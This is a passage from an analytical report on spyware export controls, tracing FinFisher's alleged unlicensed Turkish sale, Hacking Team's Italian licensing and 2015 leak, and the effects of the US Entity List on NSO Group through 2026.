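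Prosecutors in Munich later said they think the software reached Turkey through a 2015 deal. DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023) reports that FinFisher agreed to sell monitoring software to Turkish intelligence, with training and support, for more than €5 million. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller, and prosecutors say this was meant to hide FinFisher's role. Neither Germany nor Bulgaria issued a licence, according to The Local. Prosecutors also accuse the group of falsifying export documents to conceal the destination, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *Germany* (2023).

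The spyware surfaced two years after the contract. In summer 2017, members of Turkey's opposition marched for three weeks against the arrests and dismissals that followed the failed coup of 2016. On 29 June someone registered a website that imitated the march's own site, and fake Twitter accounts directed opposition supporters to it. The site offered an Android app disguised as a cloud service for organising. Once opened, the app hid its icon from the home screen and let the operator listen to calls, read WhatsApp and Telegram messages, and track the phone's location.

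Access Now's analysts compared the app with FinSpy code leaked in 2014 and found that some functions, including the one for monitoring phone calls, were identical word for word. The app also contained German file names and the label "FIN_GIFT". Its components showed that it was built in September or October 2016, well after the licence requirement took effect. Cure53, a German security company, checked the analysis. These findings are much stronger evidence of the app's link to FinSpy than of who sold it. Someone else could have adapted the leaked code, but GFF argued that the leak was too incomplete to build a working product. The new version also fixed weaknesses that the leak had exposed, as one would expect from the original developers.

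FinFisher denied supplying Turkey or breaking export law, according to Bloomberg's *Spyware Vendor FinFisher Claims Insolvency Amid Investigation*. It also won an injunction in Berlin against early press coverage of the complaint. Prosecutors continued investigating, with help from Sweden, Cyprus, Malaysia, Bulgaria and Romania. In October 2020 investigators searched FinFisher's offices in Germany and Romania. When prosecutors moved to seize the company's accounts, it stopped trading and, in March 2022, filed for insolvency, according to ECCHR. In May 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers with intentionally violating licensing requirements. GFF's *Illegal Spyware Exports* covers the case up to those charges and mentions no verdict.

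If the prosecutors are right, the licence requirement did not prevent the Turkish sale. But it gave them an offence to charge, and the investigation helped put a major vendor out of business. The vendor closed about seven years after the contract and nearly five after the attack on the marchers, which is long enough for a police force or intelligence service to do a great deal of harm.

The closure also gives little evidence about whether the controls pushed buyers to worse vendors. Leaked documents suggest that Egypt, Oman and Saudi Arabia were FinFisher customers, and all three were on the list of Intellexa customers that Globes published in April 2022. That was only a month after FinFisher's insolvency, so those governments had probably signed with Intellexa while FinFisher was still trading. They may have been adding a vendor rather than replacing one. FinFisher was also hardly an accountable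 vendor by then, if it was exporting without licences and using false papers.

### The vendors that stayed

Other European companies did not move. Bromley writes that makers of the systems the entry targeted knew it covered them and were applying for licences. His evidence is a February 2015 statement by the Italian vendor Hacking Team that it was complying with the law. A vendor's statement about its own compliance is weak evidence, and Hacking Team was working under one of Italy's global licences.

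FinFisher and Hacking Team sold similar products under the same Wassenaar text. German officials handled each export separately and approved none, and FinFisher allegedly sold without a licence. Hacking Team, which had a licence covering many destinations, stayed in Italy and announced its compliance. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast suggests that vendors complied more readily where compliance did little to limit their sales. If so, counting the companies that stayed would overstate how many sales the controls prevented.

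A licence can also help a vendor. One European maker of internet-monitoring systems said that having an export licence made its government more likely to support it, politically and financially, if changed conditions in the buyer's country forced it to cancel a contract. People who hold the displacement view value supervised vendors for a similar reason, because someone can make them stop. But some European companies tried to get round the controls and, according to Al Jazeera reporting cited by Bromley, a few offered surveillance systems to states under EU sanctions.

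### Where a licence stops short

Moving to a country that doesn't apply the Wassenaar list is harder than the FinFisher story suggests. At least 64 states apply the list, including about 22 non-members such as Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Bromley and Maletta estimate that the states that apply the list are home to 95 per cent of the companies that make surveillance tools. A vendor choosing a base is therefore mostly looking for a lenient licensing office rather than a country without rules.

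The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each licensing decision to the exporting state, and its guidelines on human rights cover conventional weapons but not dual-use goods. Denmark reportedly approved the sale of internet-monitoring systems to Qatar, Britain approved phone interceptors for Turkey, and Greece admitted licensing Predator for export to Madagascar. Refusing a sale can also be difficult, because in many states a company can challenge the refusal in court, where the government may have to show a risk that the buyer would use the product in a serious violation. A phone infection is harder to connect to a later arrest than a rifle is to a killing. In April 2025 the EU changed its criteria so that officials should refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the product would "facilitate" repression, even if it would not be used to carry out the repression directly.

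Licensing also depends on something crossing a border. Software can cross by email or download, which leaves customs officers nothing physical to inspect, and smaller states may lack the digital forensics skills to investigate. The rules are least clear for spyware that stays on the vendor's own servers. FinFisher's FinSpy was already close to that model, since GFF noted that customers could not normally set up or run its servers without the manufacturer's involvement. The EU was still drafting common guidelines on electronic transfers in September 2025, and Bromley and Maletta expected them to cover cloud services.

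The EU tried to close other gaps when it rewrote its dual-use regulation in 2021. Article 5 lets governments require a licence for a surveillance tool that is not on the control list if the buyer may use it for repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a risk must report it. As of September 2025, there were no reports of any government or company triggering this procedure. Only five member states had adopted a standing licence requirement for unlisted tools by October 2024.

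The provision's low use is less of a concern for finished spyware, because the list already covers most of it. The provision matters more for tools that fall just below the list's technical thresholds. At least 15 companies in the EU make digital forensics systems, which extract data from phones in police possession, yet member states reported only two licences or applications for them in 2021 and 2022 combined. Either very few such systems left the EU, or most left without needing permission.

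Every member must agree to a change to the Wassenaar list, and Russia is a member. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have found it harder to agree on controls for new technologies, though the arrangement was still functioning in September 2025. That month the European Commission, for the first time, added items to the EU list that the international export control regimes had not adopted. The EU could add new kinds of surveillance tools the same way, without Russia's consent.

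## Did Hacking Team's customers go elsewhere?

Many governments that bought spyware from Hacking Team also bought from its rivals, but Italy's export controls explain few of those purchases. Sudan is the only customer Hacking Team clearly dropped while officials were pressing the company. Most of the others could still buy legally in July 2015, when hackers broke into the company and published about 400 GB of its emails, invoices and source code.

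Because of that leak, outsiders know more about Hacking Team's dealings with licensing officials than about any other vendor's. David Vincenzetti co-founded the company in Milan in 2003. It sold first to Italian police, prosecutors and intelligence services and then abroad, according to *Trojan & Co* (2017), a report by CILD, a coalition of Italian civil liberties groups. Its product, Remote Control System, later sold as Galileo, infected computers and phones. The Intercept's *Hacking Team Emails Expose Proposed Death Squad Deal, Secret U.K. Sales Push* (2015) ranks the company's main customers by sales in a list of 35 countries, with Mexico first and Italy second.

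### Sudan and the export freeze of 2014

In June 2014 a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on Sudan wrote to Hacking Team to ask about sales there. The company did not reply for months. The Intercept (2015) reported that Hacking Team's records showed Sudan's intelligence service had paid €960,000 for its spyware in 2012.

In March 2014 Privacy International asked Italy's economic development ministry to use the EU's "catch-all" clause, which lets a government require an export licence for goods that are not on the control list. The ministry applied the clause to Hacking Team that autumn, citing "possible uses concerning internal repression and violations of human rights". Educational Software News' *Hacking Team, the spy software to countries that violate human rights* (2015), a translated newspaper article, dates the ministry's letter to 30 October. Hacking Team then needed approval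 for every export, two months before the Wassenaar entry took effect in the EU.

Vincenzetti told a colleague that the company had about two million in funds and spent about 500,000 a month, so the money would have lasted about four months. He also feared that customers would sue over contracts the company could no longer fulfil. The company appealed to its investors and its government contacts, including the Carabinieri (Italy's military police) and the prime minister's office. The first export approval arrived in late November. Vincenzetti wrote that he was sure the prime minister's office had pressed the ministry, though he did not know exactly who had pressed hardest.

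Hacking Team cut off Sudan on 24 November, during these talks. Its chief operating officer, Giancarlo Russo, wrote that month that the company was discussing export limits with the ministry and that Sudan was the most sensitive case. So export supervision ended a contract although nobody had formally refused a licence. In January 2015 the company told the UN panel that it was not selling to Sudan, and it later declined to discuss past sales. The Sudanese may not have lost much, since an engineer who trained them in January 2014 noted that 90 per cent had trouble typing a username.

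Accounts differ on what rules applied that winter. The Intercept and Human Rights Watch (2015) report that the ministry withdrew its order in November. Motherboard, a technology news site, reports that Vincenzetti later told his staff the company had needed a licence for each sale until April 2015. Both could be true if the ministry dropped the catch-all order but kept approving exports one at a time. None of these accounts describes a refused application.

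### The authorisation for 46 countries

On 3 April 2015 the ministry gave Hacking Team a three-year global authorisation to sell in 46 countries without asking again. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* reproduces the list, which includes only nine countries that belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement at the time, although The Intercept and Human Rights Watch described the authorisation as covering Wassenaar members. The others included Bahrain, Bangladesh, Egypt, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan.

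The list closely matched the company's existing business. Of the 35 countries in the sales ranking, 28 were outside the EU, and 25 of those were on the list. The other three were Panama, Russia and Sudan. Their absence does not necessarily mean that Italy refused them, since Hacking Team may not have asked to include them.

The authorisation did require the company to report where it sold. The ministry later said that it knew of exports in 2015 to Malaysia, Egypt, Thailand, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, Lebanon and Brazil. It knew much less about who would use the software. Educational Software News' *Hacking Team* (2016), another translated newspaper article, reports that Ivan Scalfarotto, a junior minister, told parliament in 2016 that this type of authorisation did not require officials to examine the end user beforehand. A committee from several ministries had to give an opinion on each authorisation,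 but the economic development ministry could overrule it.

Ethiopia's case shows how little this arrangement restrained the company. The country's Information Network Security Agency had been a customer since 2011. In December 2013 someone used Hacking Team's spyware to attack employees of ESAT, an Ethiopian opposition-leaning broadcaster run from abroad, and Citizen Lab traced the attack to the Ethiopian government. On 9 March 2015 Citizen Lab published evidence of new attacks, and Vincenzetti suspended the account. The agency replied that its target, ESAT's managing director, led a terrorist organisation. Hacking Team's operations chief favoured closing the account but noted that "700k is a relevant sum".

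On 3 April, less than four weeks after Citizen Lab's second report, Italy authorised sales to Ethiopia. Hacking Team restored the agency's access and proposed a larger contract with more training and staff on site. Hacking Team's executives complained mainly that the agency's clumsiness had exposed their product. The agency had reused an email address from an earlier attack.

### Sales through other companies

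Hacking Team made some sales through intermediaries, which made it harder for Italian officials to see the real customer. It sold to two Moroccan security services through Al Fahad Smart Systems, a company in the United Arab Emirates. By April 2015 this route no longer avoided any restriction, because Italy had authorised sales to both Morocco and the Emirates.

NICE Systems, an Israeli surveillance company, won contracts for Hacking Team in Azerbaijan and Thailand. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* adds that NICE appears to have sold the system to Uzbekistan and Denmark. NICE was also looking for buyers in Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan. Hacking Team itself demonstrated the system to Belarusian intelligence officers in Qatar in October 2014, the month the ministry froze its exports. None of these last four countries was on the list of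 46, and it is unclear whether any of them bought the system.

The closest thing to displacement in the leaked files is a bid in Bangladesh. In 2014 the Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit that Human Rights Watch calls a "death squad", tried to buy a device that imitates a phone mast from the Swiss company Neosoft. An officer of the unit told Bangladeshi media that Switzerland had stopped the export just before shipment. The unit kept looking for surveillance equipment, and in May 2015 a Hacking Team representative demonstrated the company's spyware at the unit's headquarters in Dhaka. A local reseller submitted a bid the next month.

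A buyer that one country had refused was negotiating with a vendor in another. But the refused product could not do what spyware does, so the buyer may have wanted both products all along. The leak came before any contract award was reported. The second vendor was also a licensed European company, and its government had approved sales to the buyer's country. A stricter Italian list of approved countries could have blocked the sale.

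### The breach, the revocation and Memento Labs

The leak hurt customers who had never needed an export licence, including the Italian police, who had been customers since 2004. Alessandro Pansa, Italy's police chief, told the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services that the publication of Galileo's source code had halted many investigations for the long term. The police stopped using the software after the breach, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. Security Affairs' *Italian Government revoked Hacking Team's global export license* reports that by October 2015 Vincenzetti was promising customers "brand new and totally unprecedented" tools, probably because the old ones no longer worked well.

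On 31 March 2016, almost nine months after the breach, the ministry revoked the global authorisation, citing changed political conditions in some destination countries. Reporters linked the decision to the abduction, torture and murder of the Italian researcher Giulio Regeni in Egypt early that year. The ministry did not confirm the link.

The revocation ended Hacking Team's standing permission but did not bar sales to any particular buyer. The company could still sell freely within the EU and apply for a licence for each sale elsewhere. Vincenzetti told his staff that they had been through this before and knew the paperwork. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* welcomed the decision but warned that little prevented Italy from approving each request.

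In April 2019 the cybersecurity group InTheCyber took over Hacking Team and renamed it Memento Labs. Its chairman, Paolo Lezzi, later wrote in reply to a human rights organisation's questions that he had no contact with Hacking Team before the acquisition and could not comment on its conduct (Lezzi 2021). Feldstein and Kot reported in 2023 that Memento had found few new customers.

In October 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported finding Memento's newer spyware, Dante, in attacks on organisations and individuals in Russia and Belarus since 2022. Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* identifies the spyware by the name "Dante" in its code and by similarities to Hacking Team's product, which Memento kept developing until 2022. Kaspersky could not tell who ordered the attacks, and Memento did not answer questions for The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian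 systems*. It is therefore unknown whether Italy licensed the sale or whether the sale needed a licence.

### Carnegie's data on changes of vendor

The broadest evidence that buyers moved is Feldstein and Kot's inventory for the Carnegie Endowment. Using public reports of purchases and incidents between 2011 and early 2023, they found at least 74 governments that obtained spyware or digital forensics tools from companies. They class 44 of these governments as autocracies and 30 as democracies. A government that bought only forensics tools, such as those of the Israeli company Cellebrite, did not replace a spyware vendor.

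Feldstein and Kot conclude that governments have moved from FinFisher and Hacking Team to newer vendors such as NSO Group, Candiru and Cytrox, the maker of Predator. They take this as a sign that if one supplier is sanctioned, others will fill the gap. But they do not test whether export controls caused the change. They also warn that FinFisher, Hacking Team and NSO appear most often partly because journalists concentrated on them. They add that the 2015 leak revealed far more about Hacking Team than anyone knew about its competitors.

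Their published summary lists vendors by country but doesn't date each purchase. It lists Hacking Team for 30 countries, 16 of which also have NSO, Cytrox or Candiru, but those countries could have used the vendors at the same time rather than switched. Fourteen of the 30 also have FinFisher, which was selling in the same years as Hacking Team, so buying from several vendors seems to have been common before either company collapsed.

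The summary also has errors. It omits Hacking Team as a supplier to Bahrain, Mongolia and Vietnam, though all three appear in the leaked sales ranking. It attributes the spyware used against Mamfakinch, a Moroccan news site, to RCS Lab, a different Italian vendor, probably because Hacking Team's Remote Control System is also abbreviated RCS.

Comparing the 16 countries with the Italian list narrows the possible effect of controls considerably:

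- Hungary, Poland and Spain are in the EU, so Hacking Team needed no licence to sell to them.
- Eleven others were on the list of 46: Azerbaijan, Colombia, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Morocco, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, the UAE and Uzbekistan.
- Panama was not on the list, but the accusations about its use of Pegasus concern a president who left office in July 2014, before Italy froze any exports.
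- Sudan was not on the list, and Hacking Team had already cut it off.

Italy could have refused exports to any of the eleven customers after March 2016, and Egypt seems the most likely. But the breach had already given all of them a reason to look for another vendor.

### Comparing the dates

A control can have pushed a buyer to another vendor only if it came before the move. The order of events for the buyers with the best evidence was as follows.

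| Buyer | Dealings with Hacking Team | Other vendors | Position under Italian controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Paid in 2012, cut off in November 2014 | Cytrox, probably years later | Dropped during export talks and a UN inquiry |
| Bahrain | Bought in 2013, still a customer in 2015 | FinFisher before 2013; NSO, date unclear | On the list from April 2015 |
| UAE | Customer from 2011 | FinFisher in 2011, NSO by August 2016 | On the list until March 2016 |
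| Ethiopia | Customer from 2011, licence to use the software expired by July 2015 | FinFisher; Cyberbit, date unclear | On the list until March 2016 |
| Turkey | Police still a customer in 2015 | FinFisher, allegedly in 2015 | On the list until March 2016 |

In 2012, researchers linked FinFisher, a competitor's spyware, to attacks on Bahraini activists. A Hacking Team account manager sent colleagues the story with a smiley face and mentioned an "opportunity in Bahrain". Bahrain's defence ministry bought Hacking Team's system the next year. A law firm Hacking Team consulted had found no legal bar to the sale.

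The Emirati case fits the displacement view better, at least on dates. The activist Ahmed Mansoor was a target of FinFisher's spyware in 2011 and Hacking Team's in 2012. In August 2016, five months after Italy revoked the authorisation, Citizen Lab reported an attempt to infect Mansoor's iPhone with NSO's spyware. But that was 13 months after the breach, and an attack shows only that the buyer had signed a contract by then, not when. The UAE was also adding vendors long before Italy restricted any of them.

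In Turkey, Hacking Team served the national police, while German prosecutors say FinFisher sold to the intelligence service. If they are right, the intelligence service bought from an unlicensed seller in the same year that Italy licensed Hacking Team to export to Turkey. It may have preferred FinFisher's product or wanted a system that the police did not share.

Customers may also have left for better technology. The attack on Moroccan journalists in 2012 used a Word document, and the one on ESAT used files sent through Skype. By 2016 NSO was offering zero-day exploits against iPhones. Customers who wanted to read messages on up-to-date phones had good reason to change vendors even if Hacking Team had never been breached and had kept its authorisation. The evidence does not show how much of the switching was due to NSO's product and how much to the breach, but both affected far more buyers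 than the licensing decisions did.

That leaves Sudan as the best candidate for displacement. Hacking Team's customer there was the intelligence service, whereas the Carnegie inventory links Cytrox to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Intellexa, which sells Cytrox's spyware, dates from 2019. So a Sudanese force may have obtained a more capable product from a less supervised company, but probably at least four years later and for a different user. One known refusal and one partial replacement are far too few to estimate the replacement share in the earlier formula.

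### Could anyone hold Hacking Team to account?

Hacking Team had the features that supporters of supervised vendors value. A ministry could stop its exports, and the company could cut off a customer. According to Vice, its crisis procedure explained how employees could trace a leaked copy of the spyware to a customer through a hidden mark and shut down a server that relayed the stolen data. An end-user certificate in the leaked files provided for cancelling a contract if there was evidence of human rights abuses. Hacking Team also asked Ethiopian officials about their intended targets so that it could help with the attacks, though it told Human Rights Watch that it had no access to information about whom its customers spied on.

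The company seldom used these powers against a paying customer. It suspended Ethiopia's access and then restored it. After reports in 2013 that Turkey had targeted an American citizen, Vincenzetti wrote that the company might stop supporting the Turkish client, but the client was still a customer two years later. Italian officials also had reasons to be lenient, since state agencies relied on Hacking Team's spyware and some lobbied for its exports.

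Buyers' own laws sometimes restrained sales more effectively than export controls did. London's Metropolitan Police ended talks over a £385,000 purchase in May 2014 after an internal review. British police forces doubted whether they could legally use the technology. Hacking Team would not have needed an export licence for the sale, because Britain was then in the EU.

In the formula, h₁, the harm a buyer would have done with Hacking Team, should therefore be close to the harm it could have done with an unsupervised vendor, unless an official was likely to intervene. That seems unlikely for Ethiopia in 2015. For Sudan, the UN inquiry and the ministry's order together were enough. Italian licensing gave campaigners and investigators an office to petition, which they would not have had with a vendor outside any licensing system. The ministry acted after Privacy International's letter in 2014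 and again in 2016, after the leak and Regeni's murder, but between those dates it approved nearly the whole customer list.

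## What the US Entity List did to NSO Group

NSO Group lost money, staff and a possible American buyer after the United States put it on the Entity List in November 2021, but it kept selling Pegasus, which researchers found on phones in Serbia almost five years later. The listing did not forbid any government to buy from NSO, so it could affect customers only indirectly, through lenders, suppliers, employees and officials who preferred to avoid the company. During those years NSO also faced a shorter Israeli list of approved buyer countries, a lawsuit by WhatsApp and stronger defences in Apple's phones, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the listing.

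### What the listing restricted

The Commerce Department announced NSO's listing on 3 November 2021, and it took effect the next day. American export rules let officials list a foreign organisation if they have "reasonable cause to believe", from specific facts, that it acts against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says that NSO and Candiru supplied spyware to foreign governments, which used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers. It also listed Positive Technologies, of Russia, and Computer Security Initiative Consultancy, of Singapore, for trafficking in exploits. Licence applications for exports to any of the four faced a presumption of denial, and the usual exceptions that let some goods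 be exported without a licence did not apply.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, decides which companies are on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

In *'A high-profile action'*, an interview by the Committee to Protect Journalists, the export lawyer Douglas Jacobson said that under the rule a furniture company would need a licence to send NSO a desk chair, and NSO might struggle to get a new Windows laptop. But the rule does not cover services, so an American could still travel to Israel and repair NSO's server, as long as they supplied no parts or know-how. American companies could still buy from NSO, and a German firm could sell it anything that American export rules did not cover. The restriction applied only to the names on the list, which included seven aliases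 for Candiru and none for NSO.

Jacobson doubted that the listing would cripple NSO. He thought Treasury sanctions would do much more, but the Treasury had not imposed any on NSO by June 2026, according to SpyLedger's *Mercenary spyware* (2026), a dossier on the company.

### Money, staff and the American market

NSO already owed about $500 million when the listing came, and later that month Moody's cut its credit rating to Caa2, which signals a high risk of default. In August 2022 co-founder Shalev Hulio stepped down as CEO, and NSO cut about 100 of its roughly 700 jobs. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found that Hulio was later involved in several cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues.

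NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025). Both figures come from testimony by Yaron Shohat, who succeeded Hulio. Shohat also told the court that NSO would struggle to pay large damages to WhatsApp, so he had a reason to stress the losses.

In 2022 the US defence contractor L3Harris held exploratory talks about acquiring NSO's technology, a purchase that might have rescued the company and that the listing did not forbid. The talks collapsed after the Biden administration warned that the deal would raise "serious" counterintelligence and security risks. Israel's defence ministry must approve every NSO contract, and experts told the Post that this could let Israel see what US agencies were doing with the software. People who hold the displacement view present the ministry's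 supervision as a safeguard, but American officials saw it as a reason not to buy.

President Biden's executive order of March 2023 then closed most of the federal market to NSO. Officials announcing it disclosed that Pegasus had infected the phones of at least 50 US government employees around the world. Before the order, NSO had some reason to hope for federal customers. According to *Will NSO’s US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), the FBI obtained Pegasus in 2019 for limited testing and seriously considered using it.

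American demand for spyware continued after the order, which favoured vendors with cleaner records, including Paragon, another company with Israeli roots. In April 2026 the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that ICE was using Paragon's product, according to *Rep. Summer Lee Demands Answers from Dept. of Commerce* (Office of Rep. Summer Lee, 2026). This was a kind of displacement, but towards a vendor that American officials considered safer, which is roughly what the order's designers wanted. Paragon's record soon looked less clean, because its customers allegedly targeted 90 WhatsApp users in more than two dozen countries, including journalists and civil society members.

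### Separating the listing from the other blows

Between 2021 and 2026 NSO had to deal with at least six setbacks, several of them at the same time.

| Date | Event | What NSO stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Seventeen news organisations publish the Pegasus Project, an investigation of the company's customers | Reputation |
| November 2021 | The United States lists NSO, and Apple sues it | Easy access to US goods, and the confidence of lenders |
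| By early 2022 | Israel shortens its list of approved buyer countries | Permission to sell to many governments |
| March 2023 | President Biden signs the purchasing order | The US federal market |
| May 2025 | A jury awards WhatsApp about $168 million | More than it could easily pay |
| October 2025 | A judge cuts the award and bars NSO from WhatsApp | One of its ways into phones |

The jury award came after the downgrade, the layoffs and the losses of 2023 and 2024, so it cannot have caused them, although the cost of fighting the lawsuit probably added to the losses. The listing is the most likely trigger for the downgrade, which followed within weeks. By 2022 NSO was also losing permission to sell to some countries, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of those restrictions from the effects of the listing.

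NSO's lobbying is further evidence that the listing hurt. The company spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, a large sum for a company making losses. Not all of this was a response to the listing, since some of the money was spent earlier and NSO also wanted to sell Pegasus in America. But NSO repeatedly asked officials to remove it from the list, and it would have had little reason to do so if the listing had only made it harder to buy laptops. The lobbying also fits the account of stigma that Israeli industry sources gave Israel Hayom.

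#### The WhatsApp case

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, after attackers exploited a flaw in the app to send Pegasus to about 1,400 users. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded more than $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek. In October 2025 Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4 million, about nine times the compensation, and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

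The injunction therefore mattered much more than the award that drew the headlines. NSO told the court that the injunction would put its "entire enterprise at risk" and could force it out of business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In December the judge refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, in part because she thought NSO had not shown it was likely to win, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) by the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University.

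The injunction took effect on 28 January 2026. It bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts and from giving customers access to systems that depend on the app. In June Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked the judge to hold NSO in contempt. The Wire (2026) reported that Meta had traced 23 accounts and 34 groups to NSO since the injunction began. More than 20 of the groups seemed to exist for testing, with names like "Tests in Guinea", "Tests in Mali" and "Tests in Yemen". Meta also said that a customer had sent malicious links over WhatsApp in February and April through infrastructure NSO ran. The links went to fewer than ten users, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon, according to *Meta: NSO Tried Targeting WhatsApp Users Despite Court Order* (Jungco, 2026).

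These are Meta's claims in a lawsuit, though the technical evidence is detailed. A test in Guinea does not show that Guinea's government is a customer, because a customer elsewhere may want to reach phones there. If Meta is right, NSO was still developing and supporting its product across at least 13 countries more than four years after the listing, and was willing to risk contempt of a US court to do so.

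#### Apple's countermeasures

Apple sued NSO in November 2021 and dropped the case in 2024, but Apple's engineering has probably mattered more. The company warns people when it believes spyware customers have targeted their phones, and these warnings have led some of them to researchers who could examine the phones. In September 2025 it announced a memory protection for the iPhone 17 designed to block common ways of exploiting flaws. Apple's engineers developed it partly by studying exploit chains previously used against iPhones.

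The listing raised costs for one vendor, which left room for its competitors. A ministry that cannot get Pegasus can ask another vendor. A more secure iPhone, however, makes every vendor's job harder, so a buyer gains nothing by switching unless the new vendor has found a flaw that the protection does not cover.

### Did NSO's customers leave?

NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries in its 2021 transparency report. Each customer is one agency, so a country may have several. Its reports over the next few years gave totals of about 55 customers in 31 countries. If nine countries left, NSO lost at least nine customers, so it must have gained some elsewhere to be down only about five. Turnover could be much larger, because the reports give only totals.

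The fall in the number of countries probably owes more to Israel than to the United States. Israel can refuse a licence for sales to a particular country, while the Entity List doesn't restrict NSO's sales to any country, so its direct S in the earlier formula was zero. Any customers NSO lost because of the listing left by choice or because NSO could no longer serve them well.

The stigma of the listing may have driven away the customers who did the least harm, because a police force that answers to a parliament and a critical press has more to fear from a link to a blacklisted company than a dictatorship's security service does. But NSO said in 2022 that it would focus on NATO members, which would have had the opposite effect on its customer base. Without the customers' names, nobody outside the company and the Israeli government can say which effect was larger or where the departing agencies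 went.

### American investors and the campaign for delisting

The listing did not stop Americans from investing in the companies on it. The bureau's 2021 rule named Saito Tech as one of Candiru's aliases. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* reported that the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Saito Tech in 2025. It also reported that the Atlantic Council had found 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11 the year before. Some of that rise may come from better research, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that American pressure had deterred investors.

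In October 2025 NSO confirmed that a US investor group led by the film producer Robert Simonds had acquired a controlling stake. A month later David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, became NSO's executive chairman. Friedman told Kahana (2025), in *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*, that the decision to punish the company "was political". Panagiotopoulos points out that a new American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the Entity List covers only foreign organisations. The company remains subject to Israeli oversight.

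NSO began campaigning to get off the list well before the sale. It tried to have its case raised when President Biden met Israel's prime minister in July 2022, and after the Hamas attack of October 2023 its lawyers asked for an urgent meeting with the Secretary of State. In May 2025 NSO's lobbyists arranged a meeting at the Trump White House. Officials cancelled it when they learned that the company wanted to discuss delisting, and told the Post that they had no plans to remove NSO from the list or to rescind the purchasing order.

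NSO could still be removed from the list. A company normally has to persuade the departments on the committee that it has stopped the conduct that led to its listing and no longer poses a significant risk. But Matthew Borman, who worked on export controls at the Commerce Department for more than 20 years, told the Post that all four agencies would presumably agree if the administration wanted to accommodate Israel. In December 2025 the same administration lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa.

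NSO is almost certainly still on the list as of December 2026. Representative Summer Lee treated it as blacklisted in May, and SpyLedger recorded the listing as current in June. The Commerce Department changes the list by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, and no removal was known by early December. Meta's accusations in June did not help NSO's case for removal. In Citizen Lab's *WhatsApp Accuses NSO of Fresh Pegasus Targeting* (2026), the researcher John Scott-Railton said that NSO was doing "an amazing job" of arguing that it should stay sanctioned.

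### Was NSO a responsible vendor?

According to the displacement view, controls should not drive buyers away from vendors like NSO. Israel licenses its sales, and the company says it vets its customers, investigates complaints and cuts off abusers. In its 2021 report, NSO said it had disconnected five customers since 2016, losing more than $100 million in revenue. Its next report, covering 2022 and 2023, listed six suspensions or terminations and $57 million in lost revenue. If these figures are accurate, NSO gave up substantial income to stop some abuse, and a vendor with no licence to lose might not have done so.

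Outsiders cannot check NSO's claims about its customers, because the company does not name them. The report NSO published in January 2026, as its new owners were trying to enter the American market, omitted the number of customers it had rejected, suspended or terminated. Critics cited in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* saw the report as part of the campaign to get off the Entity List. NSO also claimed in the report that it had taken part in the Pall Mall Process, a French and British initiative on the responsible use of spyware. French and British officials replied that they had never invited the company, which had answered a consultation open to anyone.

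The vetting left many abusive customers in place. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now notes that Israel approved sales of Pegasus to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. NSO has long said that Pegasus cannot infect phones with American numbers, but any such limit did not protect the at least 50 American officials whose phones it reached. Abuse also continued after the listing. Pegasus infected the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the European Parliament, at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023, according to *Researchers say EU lawmaker who investigated surveillance was hacked by Israeli spyware* (Satter, 2026). Kouloglou had served on the parliament's committee investigating spyware.

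#### Serbia

Students in Serbia have led protests against corruption since November 2024, when a railway station canopy collapsed in Novi Sad. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, reported spyware attacks on 14 people, including activists and opposition politicians, and called them the largest wave yet documented in the country. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that one of the phones carried the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that Citizen Lab had confirmed. The attacks came in the run-up to local elections in March.

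In October, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) added the case of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. The researchers concluded with high confidence that Pegasus had infected his phone through a zero-click exploit in 2026. Apple also warned Rade Bajić, a prosecutor who had worked on a corruption case involving a planned hotel development in Belgrade. Researchers could not tell which spyware was involved in Bajić's case, according to Otto's *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (2026).

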